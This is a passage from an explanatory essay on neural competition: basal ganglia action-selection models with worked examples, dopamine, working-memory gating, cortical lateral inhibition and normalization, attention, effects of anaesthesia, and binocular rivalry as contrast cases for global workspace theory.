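*output* = max(0, 0.1 + ½ × *total salience* − *own salience*)

The 0.1 is the constant activity that blocks every action when nothing is happening. Half the total stands for the subthalamic excitation, which reaches every channel equally, and the subtraction stands for the direct pathway, which reaches only its own channel.

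| | Eating | Drinking | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience, clear leader | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Output | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Salience, close contest | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When eating leads clearly, its output falls to zero and the other two outputs rise above their resting level, so the rat eats. When the contest is close, no output falls below the resting level and no action is released, even though eating is just as salient and still leads.

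To turn outputs into movement, Prescott and colleagues let each command through at a strength equal to one minus the ratio of the channel's output to its resting output, limited to between zero and one. With a resting output of 0.1, an output of zero lets the command through in full, 0.05 lets it through at half strength, and 0.1 or more blocks it. In the example, an action therefore gets through in full only if its salience exceeds the combined salience of its rivals by at least 0.2. This is stricter than choosing the most salient action, which may still not move the animal.

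Positive feedback changes the outcome of the close contest. If the rat is already eating and this adds 0.2 to the salience of eating, the three saliences become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the output for eating falls to zero. The rat keeps eating, although it could not have started under the same conditions, and this persistence prevents dithering.

To add the subthalamic interrupt, suppose a sudden noise raises every output by 0.3 while eating is the clear leader. The outputs become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and the rat freezes. If the noise also raises the salience of escape to 1.1, then when the interrupt ends, the output is zero for escape and 0.5 for eating, so the rat runs.

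The simplified version fails when there are many weak competitors. With two rivals at 0.1 each, eating at 0.6 is easily selected. With seven such rivals, the total is 1.3 and the output for eating is 0.15, so the rat does nothing, even though eating is still by far the strongest candidate. In the full model, the external segment of the globus pallidus corrects for this by adjusting the diffuse excitation to the number of competitors.

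### A release signal with little content

The arithmetic would be the same if the channels stood for a reach, a yawn and a glance. According to Prescott and colleagues, the selector can work from the salience of each option without any information about what the option is. The output for eating amounts to "go" on one channel and does not specify where the food is, what it looks like or how to pick it up.

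Redgrave and colleagues suggest how the striatum could obtain the salience of a signal without its content. They cite a model by Koechlin and Burnod in which the pattern of activity across a population of cortical neurons represents what a signal is about and the overall intensity of firing represents how much it matters. A selector could compare the intensities and ignore the patterns. Recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys fit this suggestion, since the strength of the population's activity influenced when the animal moved rather than where.

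Experiments that release this brake give more direct evidence. When researchers silenced output neurons in a rat's substantia nigra with the drug muscimol, the rat could not resist turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and trying to bite it. It could still coordinate its head and mouth to find and bite a moving object. The basal ganglia could not have been sending a timed sequence of instructions for this movement, because their output was gone. Other circuits guided the movement, and the rat had lost the ability to hold it back.

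Cells in the striatum respond to sights, rewards and remembered context. Redgrave and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that the basal ganglia handle content, because all of these affect salience, and a cell that helps to compute salience would be expected to reflect them. This is a fair reply, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute by recording from the striatum, since almost any response could count as part of a salience calculation. A better test would be to examine the signals that the output nuclei pass on.

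The choice of channel also carries some information. If a hundred channels each control a different action, a release on one of them distinguishes that action from the other 99. But the signal is useful only to the circuit that already holds the command. A memory system that received the signal for eating could not work out from it that there was a seed under the leaf on the left. In the simulated workspace of Dehaene and his colleagues, by contrast, the self-sustaining activity represents the stimulus.

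Mannella and Baldassarre (2015), in *Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia*, propose that the basal ganglia may choose among patterns of activity over time within one population of cortical cells, instead of among separate populations. In their simulations, which control an arm and a hand, the basal ganglia set which kind of movement the cortex produces, such as a rhythmic scratch or a reach to a point. Direct connections between cortical areas act faster and carry the fine detail of the movement as it unfolds, so here too the detail bypasses the basal ganglia.

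### Dopamine, a broadcast of one number

The basal ganglia also contain a signal that spreads widely, carried by dopamine neurons that project from the midbrain to the striatum. Dopamine makes cells of the direct pathway, which mostly carry D1 receptors, more responsive to their inputs, and cells of the indirect pathway, which mostly carry D2 receptors, less responsive. In the model that Prescott and colleagues use, a single parameter λ between 0 and 1 represents the background level of dopamine. The model multiplies the input to every D1 unit by 1 + λ and the input to every D2 unit by 1 − λ, whatever action the unit's channel controls.

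Even if dopamine scales the subtracted salience of every channel by the same factor, it can change which action wins in the three-channel example. In the close contest, a factor of 1.2 breaks the deadlock by bringing the output for eating to zero while drinking stays blocked at 0.1. A factor of 1.5 brings the outputs for both eating and drinking to zero, and the rat tries to do both. A factor of 0.8 blocks eating even when it is the clear leader, with an output of 0.12, but eating gets through again if its salience rises from 0.6 to 1.0.

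Prescott and colleagues found a similar range of effects in a small robot modelled on a hungry rat. The robot had to carry cylinders representing food to lit corners representing safety, while its basal ganglia model chose among five behaviours. As they lowered the simulated dopamine, the robot slowed down and eventually could not start moving, though stronger sensory or motivational input partly relieved this. When they raised it, fragments of losing actions distorted the robot's movements, and it sometimes switched behaviour more often. In earlier work, the model selected well at a simulated dopamine level (λ) of about 0.2, and from 0.4 upwards it increasingly released several channels at once. The slowness at low levels resembles Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die, but the robot's salience weights were tuned by hand, so it can only suggest why patients have these symptoms.

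Dopamine neurons also fire in brief bursts. Redgrave and colleagues report that a burst begins 50 to 100 milliseconds after a new or rewarding stimulus and lasts 100 to 150 milliseconds. It usually comes before the eyes have moved to the stimulus, so it can hardly depend on detailed inspection. Once a tone reliably predicts juice, the neurons burst at the tone instead of the juice, and they pause if the juice fails to arrive. Many researchers interpret these changes as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Coizet and colleagues describe a newer proposal that the burst helps an animal work out which unexpected events its own actions caused.

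In the prediction-error account, the signal is one number. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition between the Basal Ganglia and the Cortex* (Topalidou, Kase and colleagues, 2019) defines it as *R* − *V*, where *R* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and *V* is the current estimate of the chosen option's value. If *V* is 0.5 and a reward arrives, the error is 0.5, and with the model's learning rate of 0.025, the estimate rises to 0.5125. The same error also adjusts the connections from cortex to striatum, in proportion to how active each receiving group of striatal cells was. The error would be the same for juice or a grape of equal value. Learning is specific to the chosen option because only some cells were active when the error signal arrived.

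Dopamine is therefore a counterexample to a loose version of global workspace theory, on which a signal is conscious if enough of the brain receives it. A region that receives only dopamine's prediction error signal cannot distinguish a surprise caused by a light from one caused by a tone. The workspace broadcasts content that each receiving process can use in its own way, and a single number that turns them all up or down carries no such content.

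### Gating working memory

Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the basal ganglia might select in cognition as well as in movement, by settling competition between cortical systems for limited memory or attention. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank developed a detailed model along these lines, called prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory. Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds while a person uses it. In the model, the prefrontal cortex holds this information and the basal ganglia control when it is replaced.

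The gate lets working memory keep its contents at some times and update them at others. Someone who has just heard a door code needs to remember it while a colleague talks about train times, but replace it if the colleague then corrects the code. In the proposal, a "go" signal from the basal ganglia releases a loop between thalamus and cortex, which lets one part of the prefrontal cortex take in a new item. Without the signal, that part keeps what it has. Through dopamine signals, the circuit learns when opening the gate tends to lead to reward.

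The anatomy makes it plausible that the basal ganglia select thoughts as well as movements. O'Reilly's textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Basal Ganglia Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning*, describes parallel loops of the same general form through motor cortex, eye-movement areas and several parts of the prefrontal cortex. But similar anatomy does not show that the loops perform the same operation, and Mannella and Baldassarre object that models in which the basal ganglia release a group of cortical cells do not explain how that group then controls a movement or a thought.

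If the basal ganglia control which items enter working memory, they are less separate from conscious access than their role in movement suggests. Items in working memory are among the clearest examples of contents that people can report and reason about, so a circuit that admits them would help determine what becomes accessible, much as Trapp and colleagues propose. The cortex would still hold the content, which would never pass through the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, and the signal that opens the gate could be the same for a door code, a face or a plan. Researchers have since found that transformers can learn a comparable gate.

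### Do the basal ganglia select at all?

*Concurrent activation of striatal direct and indirect pathways during action initiation* (Cui, Jun and colleagues, 2013) found that activity in both pathways rose when mice started an action and stayed low while they were inactive. The study recorded from each population of striatal cells separately in freely moving mice. The cells were made to produce a protein that glows when calcium enters them, which happens when they are active, and an optical fibre was used to measure the light. Joint activity on one side of the brain came before movements towards the opposite side and predicted specific movements within 500 milliseconds. These results conflict with a simple reading that the circuit diagram long encouraged, in which the direct pathway is an accelerator and the indirect pathway a brake. If the pathways simply opposed each other, the indirect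 pathway should have been quiet when a mouse began to act.

This joint activity is strong evidence against the idea that one pathway simply promotes movement and the other suppresses it, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that the basal ganglia select actions. In the worked example, releasing one action goes together with extra inhibition of its rivals, so a selector would need both kinds of signal at the moment of choice. According to *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, some researchers used this argument to reconcile the finding with the classic model. The review also offers a simpler explanation, which is that single fibres from the cortex contact cells of both pathways. Some joint activity should therefore be expected for the same action, and the balance between the pathways may matter more than whether both are active.

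In later experiments with more complicated actions, the relationship between the pathways changed during the action. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* describes a task in which mice learned to press a lever four times with increasing speed. Cells of both pathways were active at the start and end of the sequence. In between, some direct-pathway cells stayed active while indirect-pathway cells were inhibited. *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* (Tecuapetla, Jin and colleagues) found that mice need both pathways to start and carry out learned sequences smoothly.

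*Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* manipulated each pathway in mice choosing between options. The direct pathway affected choice linearly, while the indirect pathway's effect followed an upside-down U and depended on the inputs and the state of the network. Neither a model in which the pathways oppose each other nor one in which they simply cooperate could reproduce these results. The researchers propose that the direct pathway supports the selected action while the indirect pathway suppresses its surroundings and adjusts to context. All of these accounts still give the basal ganglia a role in selecting actions.

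A more serious challenge comes from recordings made while monkeys were still deciding. In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022) used a task in which 15 tokens jumped one by one, every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to a random target on the left or right. The monkey had to reach for the target it expected to end up with the most tokens. It could reach at any time, and the remaining tokens then moved faster, so a quick guess saved time at the risk of an error. The evidence at each moment can be calculated exactly. For example, if the first five tokens all go right, the right target has about a 95 per cent chance of finishing with the majority.

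Researchers recorded from 736 neurons in two monkeys, including 51 in the external and 56 in the internal segment of the globus pallidus. They looked for the few patterns that explained most of the variation across the cells. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and two motor areas, the dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex, one pattern closely tracked the evidence for left or right until the monkey committed to a choice. In the globus pallidus, the same pattern was unrelated to the evidence until the monkey had decided. Before then, pallidal activity mostly reflected urgency, a pressure to decide that grew over time and differed between fast and slow blocks of trials.

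This fits what Thura and Cisek had concluded from the pallidal recordings in 2017, that these nuclei contribute to committing to a choice but do not determine it. In the team's preferred model, the brain multiplies the evidence for each option by urgency and commits when the product is large enough. Left and right compete in the motor areas of the cortex, which suddenly shift into a state specific to one option. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, argue that the same urgency also sets how vigorously an animal carries out the chosen action. Dudman and Krakauer make a related proposal in *The basal ganglia*, that the basal ganglia play a central part in controlling the speed and size of movements.

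The basal ganglia may still take part in the competition, however. The team found that the faster premotor activity moved towards commitment, the more strongly activity in the internal pallidum distinguished left from right. They suggest that a growing difference in the cortex biases the basal ganglia, which then reinforce it until one option wins. Because they did not record most of the cells at the same time, they could not establish which region led. They also did not record from the striatum, where the saliences are supposed to converge. At least for this task, the results do rule out the idea that the pallidum compares left and right throughout the deliberation.

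How much action selection depends on the basal ganglia may change with learning. Topalidou and colleagues built a model with two competitions, one through the basal ganglia and one inside the cortex, where nearby cells excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other. Either can choose alone, although the cortex is slower, and the model chooses fastest when the two agree. The striatum learns from reward, while the cortex strengthens connections between cells that are active together and so comes to favour the options the animal has chosen most often. With practice, control passes from the basal ganglia to the cortex without a separate transfer mechanism.

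The researchers tested the model on two macaques that chose between two symbols, one rewarded on 75 per cent of trials and the other on 25 per cent. Before each first session with a new pair, they injected muscimol into the internal pallidum on both sides to block its output. The monkeys stayed at chance over 60 trials, choosing the better symbol 43 per cent of the time in the first ten trials and 49 per cent in the last ten. The next day, with a saline injection and the same symbols, they chose the better one on 67 per cent of the first ten trials. They had therefore learned the values during the first session, even though they were choosing at chance. In an earlier experiment by the same group, monkeys whose pallidal output was blocked could still choose well between symbols they already knew.

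That earlier result makes it unlikely that the drug simply left the monkeys unable to choose. The monkeys seem to have needed the blocked output to use newly learned values, but only until the cortex had learned the options. The samples are small, with 12 pairs of sessions in two animals, but the model had predicted the hidden learning before the team looked for it.

Other researchers propose that the cortex chooses even earlier. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* describes a hypothesis by Nambu in which the cortex selects a response, the hyperdirect pathway then inhibits all movements, and the direct pathway determines when the selected one starts. People with Parkinson's disease have trouble starting movements, as this hypothesis predicts. But *Clinical severity in Parkinson's disease is determined by decline in cortical compensation* attributes this trouble to a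 loss of urgency, so the symptom does not establish which role the basal ganglia play.

Other evidence on learning points the opposite way. According to *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion*, animals need the motor cortex to learn certain precisely timed skills, but can then perform them without it, relying on circuits connected to a part of the striatum. The two findings may differ because choosing between known symbols is a different task from producing a practised movement. Together they make it unsafe to assume that, for all behaviour, the basal ganglia guide learning and the cortex then takes over.

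The clearest evidence that the basal ganglia select actions comes from animals with little or no cortex. Redgrave and colleagues report that rats still eat, groom, mate, orient and defend themselves after most of the forebrain is removed, while damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. The cortical competition described by Thura and colleagues therefore cannot be organising them. These brainstem behaviours, along with choices between newly learned options, are better contrast cases for the workspace than well-practised decisions, because the basal ganglia may add only urgency to a practised decision. If so, they hold no competition whose winner could have failed to become conscious.

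## Lateral inhibition and normalization in the cortex

Redgrave and colleagues argue for a central switch only where the competitors lie far apart. They expect neighbouring cells to settle many contests through lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Keffer Hartline and Floyd Ratliff described this inhibition mathematically in the 1950s, working on the eye of the horseshoe crab. Liu and Passaglia (2009) explain in *Using the Horseshoe Crab, Limulus Polyphemus, in Vision Research* that the animal is large and hardy, and its retinal neurons are big and easy to reach.

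The eye consists of many separate light-sensing units called ommatidia. A unit fires faster when light falls on it, but more slowly when light also falls on the units around it. Hartline and Ratliff described this with one equation for each unit *p*:

*r*ₚ = *e*ₚ − Σⱼ *K*ₚⱼ (*r*ⱼ − *r*⁰ₚⱼ)

Here *r*ₚ is the unit's firing rate and *e*ₚ is the rate it would have if it alone were lit. *K*ₚⱼ is the strength of the inhibition from neighbour *j*, and *r*⁰ₚⱼ is the rate that the neighbour must exceed before it inhibits the unit. The inhibition depends on the neighbour's actual firing rate, which is itself lowered by inhibition, so all the rates have to settle together.

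Suppose a row of units crosses an edge between light and dark. Each bright unit would fire at 10 by itself and each dark unit at 5. Every unit inhibits its two immediate neighbours with a strength of 0.25, and the thresholds are zero. Far from the edge, the bright units settle at 6.7 and the dark ones at 3.3. The bright unit at the edge reaches 7.9 because its one dark neighbour inhibits it less. The dark unit beside it drops to 2.1 because its one bright neighbour inhibits it more. *Application of the SP theory of intelligence* describes Ratliff and Hartline's 1959 recordings of this effect. They moved a bright and a dark rectangle step by step across the eye while recording from one ommatidium. With the other units masked, its rate simply fell from high to low. Without the mask, the rate peaked on the bright side of the edge and dipped on the dark side.

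This competition needs no central switch and need not have a winner. Every unit in the example keeps firing, and the eye's output shows the edge more sharply. Hartline and Ratliff also found that light on a third area could make the unit they were recording from fire faster, if that area was too far away to inhibit the unit but close enough to inhibit its neighbours. This is disinhibition, which also occurs in the direct pathway of the basal ganglia.

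### Interneurons and the surround

In the cortex, pyramidal cells provide most of the excitation and interneurons provide the inhibition. Neuroscientists sort many interneurons into three classes by the molecules they contain. Those with parvalbumin mostly inhibit pyramidal cells near the cell body, and those with somatostatin inhibit the dendrites, the branches that receive input. A third class, which contains vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP), mainly inhibits the other two, so its activity releases pyramidal cells from inhibition.

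The first two classes suppress responses in somewhat different ways. *Response-dependent dynamics of cell-specific inhibition in cortical networks in vivo* used light to activate one class at a time and compared each cell's responses with and without the extra inhibition. Parvalbumin cells tended to divide responses, while somatostatin cells came closer to subtracting a fixed amount, as in the crab's equation. Neither effect was purely divisive or purely subtractive.

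The best-studied result of inhibition in visual cortex is surround suppression. A neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1) responds to a small patch of the visual field. If a striped pattern, or grating, grows beyond that patch, the response often falls, although nothing inside the patch has changed. *Locomotion Controls Spatial Integration in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports this for 60 of 89 neurons in awake mice. These neurons typically responded 30 per cent more strongly to their preferred size than to the largest grating. In the other 29, the response levelled off or kept rising as the grating grew.

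Cortical interneurons may not cause all of this suppression. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, report general agreement that lateral inhibition contributes, but little direct evidence that inhibition within the cortex plays a major part. Some of the suppression may reach V1 from earlier stages of the visual system.

Experiments in the touch cortex provide more direct evidence of local competition. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, researchers used light to activate chosen neurons, sometimes while also stimulating the whiskers. Whisker stimulation reduced the response to the light, and the reduction was larger in sessions where the surrounding network responded more strongly to the whiskers (correlation of −0.49). Because the researchers controlled which neurons they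 activated, a weaker signal from the whiskers cannot explain the reduction.

### The normalization equation

The usual mathematical description of this kind of suppression is normalization, which divides a neuron's response by the pooled activity of a group. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger reviewed the evidence for it in 2012. In its common form, neuron *i* with drive *D*ᵢ has the response

*R*ᵢ = *D*ᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ *D*ⱼⁿ)

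The drive is the input the neuron would respond to if it had no neighbours. The constant σ is the drive at which a neuron by itself reaches half its maximum response. The sum runs over the whole group, including the neuron itself. According to *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, the exponent *n* is typically about 2 in V1.

Suppose two neurons have drives of 4 and 2, and σ is 1. With *n* = 2, the first responds at 16/(1 + 16 + 4), or 0.76, and the second at 4/21, or 0.19. The table compares this with other exponents and with each drive presented alone.

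| *n* | Drive 4 alone | Drive 2 alone | Drive 4, together | Drive 2, together | Ratio, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 16 |

With *n* = 2, the weaker neuron responds almost as strongly as its rival when each is driven alone, but loses about three quarters of its response when both are driven. With *n* = 4, it hardly responds when both are driven, which is close to winner-take-all. The two neurons share a denominator, so the ratio between their responses is always (4/2)ⁿ. A larger exponent increases this ratio, while the division keeps the total response below 1. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* uses a simulated network to explain how a visual system could estimate the number of objects. The network's exponent sets where it falls between linear normalization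 and winner-take-all. Nearby neurons count for more in the normalizing sum than distant ones, which makes the competition local.

Real V1 populations show both ends of this range. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, recorded from cat V1 while showing two superimposed gratings. The population response was a weighted sum of its responses to each grating alone. Both gratings contributed when their contrasts were similar, and the stronger one dominated when the contrasts differed greatly. They report that a single normalization model fitted the entire range and also predicted electrical activity from human V1. Competition can therefore look graded or all-or-none depending only on how unequal the inputs are.

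Even with a high exponent, however, normalization selects only weakly. If the drives are 4 and 3.9 and *n* is 4, the responses are 0.52 and 0.47, so there is no winner. The responses also depend only on the current drives, whereas a content in the simulated workspace can persist after its stimulus has gone and block a stronger one that arrives later.

Normalization occurs far beyond V1. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* lists findings of normalization in smell, hearing, touch, attention, working memory and decision-making, and describes it as an automatic gain control that lets neurons work over a wide range of input strengths. *A Model of Binocular Rivalry and Cross-orientation Suppression* uses the same equation for the inhibition between cells that respond to different images in the two eyes. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation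 of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* notes that softmax, which sets attention weights in transformers, is also a divisive normalization, with exponentials in place of powers. Because normalization is so common, it is a poor marker of conscious access.

### One circuit, two regimes

An animal choosing between two options seems to need both a graded comparison and a clear winner. In the parietal cortex of monkeys, neurons first reflect the value of each option relative to the others, and later only the choice. A normalization model could describe this shift by changing its exponent between the two stages, but that would not explain how a circuit could make the shift. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* (Shen, Louie and colleagues, 2023) proposes that VIP interneurons cause it through disinhibition.

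Their model has three units for each option. An excitatory unit, R, receives the option's value as input. An inhibitory unit, G, receives input from the R units of all the options and divides the activity of the R unit for its own option. A third unit, D, receives input from the R unit for its own option and inhibits that option's G unit. A signal from outside the circuit sets β, the parameter that controls how strongly R drives D.

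The model's equations also contain baseline inputs and self-excitation. Without these, and with all other connection strengths set to 1, each R settles at

*R*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ / (1 + *G*ᵢ), where *G*ᵢ = (total *R*) − β*R*ᵢ

and *G*ᵢ cannot fall below zero. Suppose option A has a value of 18 and option B a value of 12.

| β | Activity for A | Activity for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 18 | 0.6 |

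In the normalizing regime, at β = 0, both options face the same inhibition of 5, and their activities keep the 3:2 ratio of the values. As β rises, each R unit reduces the inhibition on itself in proportion to its own activity, so A, which is ahead, gains more than B and inhibits B more strongly. At β = 1.4, A has no inhibition left and B is almost silent. However, if B had already been at 12 when A's input arrived, B would have stayed there and held A's activity at about 1.4.

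Shen and colleagues found that when the two inputs are equal and β is zero, the circuit has one stable state, in which both options are equally active. When β is high enough, it has two stable states, one for each option, and an unstable balance between them, so noise determines which option wins. Klatzmann and colleagues found a similar unstable point in their model of ignition. Activity can also sustain itself without a workspace. When Shen and colleagues added enough self-excitation, activity outlasted the input. With β at zero, it kept the ratio between the values, though noise made the ratio drift, and with β raised it kept only the largest item. A local circuit can therefore have a threshold, a single winner and a memory without sending its contents across the cortex.

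The model fits published recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys offered different amounts of water. It explained about 96 per cent of the variance in average firing rates, compared with 89 per cent for a standard model in which all options share one pool of inhibitory neurons. The standard model could easily produce a winner, but not with the settings that best fitted these firing rates. The new model also reproduced the choices and reaction times of monkeys judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Its advantage here was small, since all three models compared predicted average accuracy and speed about equally well.

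The model's weak point is its control signal, β. The researchers switched β on when each task allowed the animal to choose, so the model does not explain what produces the signal or how its timing is learned. The different interneuron types had also not been widely recorded during decisions. One prediction could distinguish the model from its rivals. Strengthening inhibition throughout the circuit should make choices faster but less accurate, whereas the standard model predicts slower choices with the same accuracy.

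### Attention and biased competition

An outside signal can also favour one competitor over another. In their biased competition account, Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed in 1995 that objects in view compete for representation in visual cortex and that attention biases this competition towards whichever object matters for the task. The bias can come from the scene itself, as when one object stands out, or from what the person is looking for.

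John Reynolds, Leonardo Chelazzi and Desimone tested the idea in 1999 by recording from visual areas V2 and V4 in monkeys. They placed two stimuli inside the area of the visual field to which one neuron responded. When the monkey attended elsewhere, the neuron's response to the pair usually lay between its responses to the two stimuli alone. For example, a cell that fired 50 times a second to one stimulus and 10 times to the other might fire about 30 times to both. When the monkey attended to one stimulus in the pair, the response moved towards its level for that stimulus alone. Attending to the less effective stimulus could therefore make the cell fire less, which a general boost to its activity would not do.

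Biased competition fits easily into the normalization equation if attention multiplies the drive from the attended stimulus before the division, as in a later model by Reynolds and Heeger. With drives of 4 and 2 and *n* = 2, doubling the weaker drive gives both neurons a response of 0.48. Tripling it gives that neuron 0.68 and the other 0.30. Only the input from outside the circuit changes between these cases.

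This complicates the use of local inhibition as a contrast case. When a person is searching for her keys, the goal in her workspace may bias the local competition, which then helps determine what enters the workspace next. But winning the local competition is still a separate event from access. In Marti and Dehaene's experiment with a rapid stream of images, the brain amplified several candidates well before it settled on the one that people reported.

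### What survives anaesthesia

General anaesthesia is the most direct way to test whether this competition requires consciousness, and much of the evidence on cortical inhibition comes from anaesthetised animals.

Basic inhibitory mechanisms in the cortex keep working under anaesthesia. *Characterization of iGABASnFR2 for in vivo mesoscale imaging of intracortical GABA dynamics* used a fluorescent sensor to track GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter in the cortex, under 1 per cent isoflurane. Touching a whisker or limb, or presenting a visual stimulus, released GABA in the matching sensory area about 75 to 150 milliseconds later. Surround suppression also occurs under anaesthesia. *The Detection of Orientation Continuity and Discontinuity by Cat V1 Neurons*, a study of anaesthetised cats, reports that the surround generally suppresses most when its stripes have the same orientation as those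 in the centre, and less when they are at right angles.

The strength and spread of inhibition change between anaesthesia and wakefulness. Haider, Häusser and Carandini (2012), in *Inhibition dominates sensory responses in awake cortex*, measured excitation and inhibition inside individual neurons of the visual cortex. Under anaesthesia, inhibition rose and fell with excitation and was strongest at the same locations. In awake animals, inhibition was much stronger than excitation and came from a far wider area. *Inhibitory control of correlated intrinsic variability in cortical networks* adds that the strong inhibition of the awake state quickly cancels excitation, which makes neurons more selective and their firing sparser. Somatostatin cells may account for part of the difference, since a reviewer of *Anesthesia Lowers Spatial Frequency Preference in the Primary Visual Cortex* notes that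 their responses increase dramatically in awake animals.

The effect of anaesthesia on surround suppression is less consistent. In mouse V1, 47 per cent of recorded groups of neurons showed suppression under isoflurane and urethane, compared with 65 per cent in awake mice. Among the suppressed groups, the largest gratings reduced the response from its peak by 45 per cent under anaesthesia and 70 per cent in awake mice. Neurons in anaesthetised mice also needed much more contrast to reach half their maximum response, about 68 per cent compared with 27 per cent in awake mice.

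That change in contrast sensitivity could explain much of the weaker suppression. It is equivalent to raising σ in the normalization equation by a factor of about 2.5. With drives of 4 and 2, *n* = 2 and σ = 2.5, the responses are 0.61 and 0.15. The weaker neuron loses 61 per cent of the response it would have alone, instead of 76 per cent, but the ratio between the two responses is still 4. On this account, anaesthesia weakens the suppression without changing which neuron responds more strongly.

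*Functional modulation of primary visual cortex by the superior colliculus* reports the opposite difference, with a mean suppression index of 0.39 in anaesthetised mice and 0.31 in awake ones. The study aimed to measure the influence of the superior colliculus and did not test the effect of anaesthesia, so the comparison carries less weight. But the finding that matters for the contrast case is that surround suppression persisted under anaesthesia in both sets of recordings.

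Competition between the two eyes' images also survives anaesthesia. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* examined 127 cells in five mice under isoflurane and xylazine, comparing their responses to a target shown alone with their responses when the other eye saw a conflicting image. The conflicting image strongly suppressed the responses, with an effect size of about one standard deviation. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found a small but significant suppression in the V1 of both awake and anaesthetised macaques. Researchers had originally linked such changes in early visual areas to conscious perception, but their survival under anaesthesia suggests that they can occur without it.

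Sleep allows a comparison without drugs. In *Enhanced cortical responsiveness during natural sleep in freely behaving mice*, researchers activated cortical neurons with a pulse of light, which produced a 30-millisecond burst of firing and then a longer period of reduced firing. On the stimulated side, the number of spikes lost in the second period averaged 56 per cent of the number gained in the burst during waking and 61 per cent during slow-wave sleep, a difference that was not significant. The measurements varied widely, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The reduced firing also may not come entirely from inhibitory cells.

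These experiments establish that cells in sensory cortex still suppress one another under anaesthesia. They do not test the switch to winner-take-all selection that Shen and colleagues model, because the evidence for that switch comes from awake monkeys making choices. This stronger, gated kind of selection could still require consciousness. The results under anaesthesia rule out only the broader claim that a content becomes accessible whenever it suppresses its neighbours.

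## Binocular rivalry between images that are not seen

If the left eye views a house and the right eye a face, people usually see the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again, rather than a mixture of the two. This alternation is called binocular rivalry. Because what they see changes while the images stay the same, a brain signal that follows the changes cannot simply be a response to the input.

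Binocular rivalry looks like competition for awareness because its outcome determines what a person sees. In a review of brain-imaging work, Zhang, Engel and Kay (2017) describe the two eyes' inputs as competing for access to perceptual awareness. If that were always true, rivalry would be a poor contrast case. That description fails if the inputs still compete when the person is aware of neither.

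### How the alternation arises

*Bistable Percepts in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study, describes the usual model, in which two sets of neurons take turns dominating because of inhibition and adaptation. Adaptation, the weakening of neurons' responses the longer they are active, is enough to make a winner-take-all circuit alternate.

The earlier units A and B, which inhibit each other with a strength of 1.5, now both receive an input of 10, and A happens to be ahead. Adaptation slowly subtracts more and more from the active unit's input, and wears off while a unit is silent.

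| Taken off A's input by adaptation | A's activity | B's activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 |

At an activity of 7, A still inhibits B by 10.5, which is more than B's input. Once A's activity drops below about 6.7, its inhibition no longer cancels B's input and B begins to fire. B then inhibits A, which weakens A's inhibition of B, and B quickly becomes dominant. Now B adapts while A recovers, until they switch again. If adaptation never reduced A's input by more than about 3.3, A would stay dominant indefinitely unless noise caused a switch. Real periods of dominance vary in length, so modellers commonly include noise.

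Two such units would alternate even if they had no connection to the rest of the brain. The model also does not specify what they represent. They could represent the left eye and the right eye, or the house and the face regardless of which eye sees each. *Bistable Percepts in the Brain* suggests that both kinds of rivalry may exist, with competition between eyes more common in early areas such as V1 and competition between stimuli dominating in higher visual areas.

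Recordings of ordinary, visible rivalry show changes at both levels. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception*, Polonsky, Blake and colleagues gave one eye a grating of higher contrast than the other. The higher-contrast grating evokes a larger response, so the size of the brain scan signal indicates which grating V1 is representing more strongly. The signal rose and fell as people's perception alternated. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis recorded from single neurons and also found changes that followed the percept. But only a small proportion of neurons in monkeys' early visual areas fire exclusively when the animal sees the image that drives them, whereas almost all do in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

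### Stripes that look like a plain disc

In 2016 Jinyou Zou, Sheng He and Peng Zhang tested whether patterns compete when people cannot see them. Neuroscience News' *Human Early Visual Cortex Subconsciously Resolves Invisible Conflicts* describes how they showed each eye a grating of red and green stripes, with the stripes in one eye at right angles to those in the other. The two colours swapped places at 30 hertz, fast enough to fuse, so both gratings looked like the same uniform yellow disc and observers saw no conflict.

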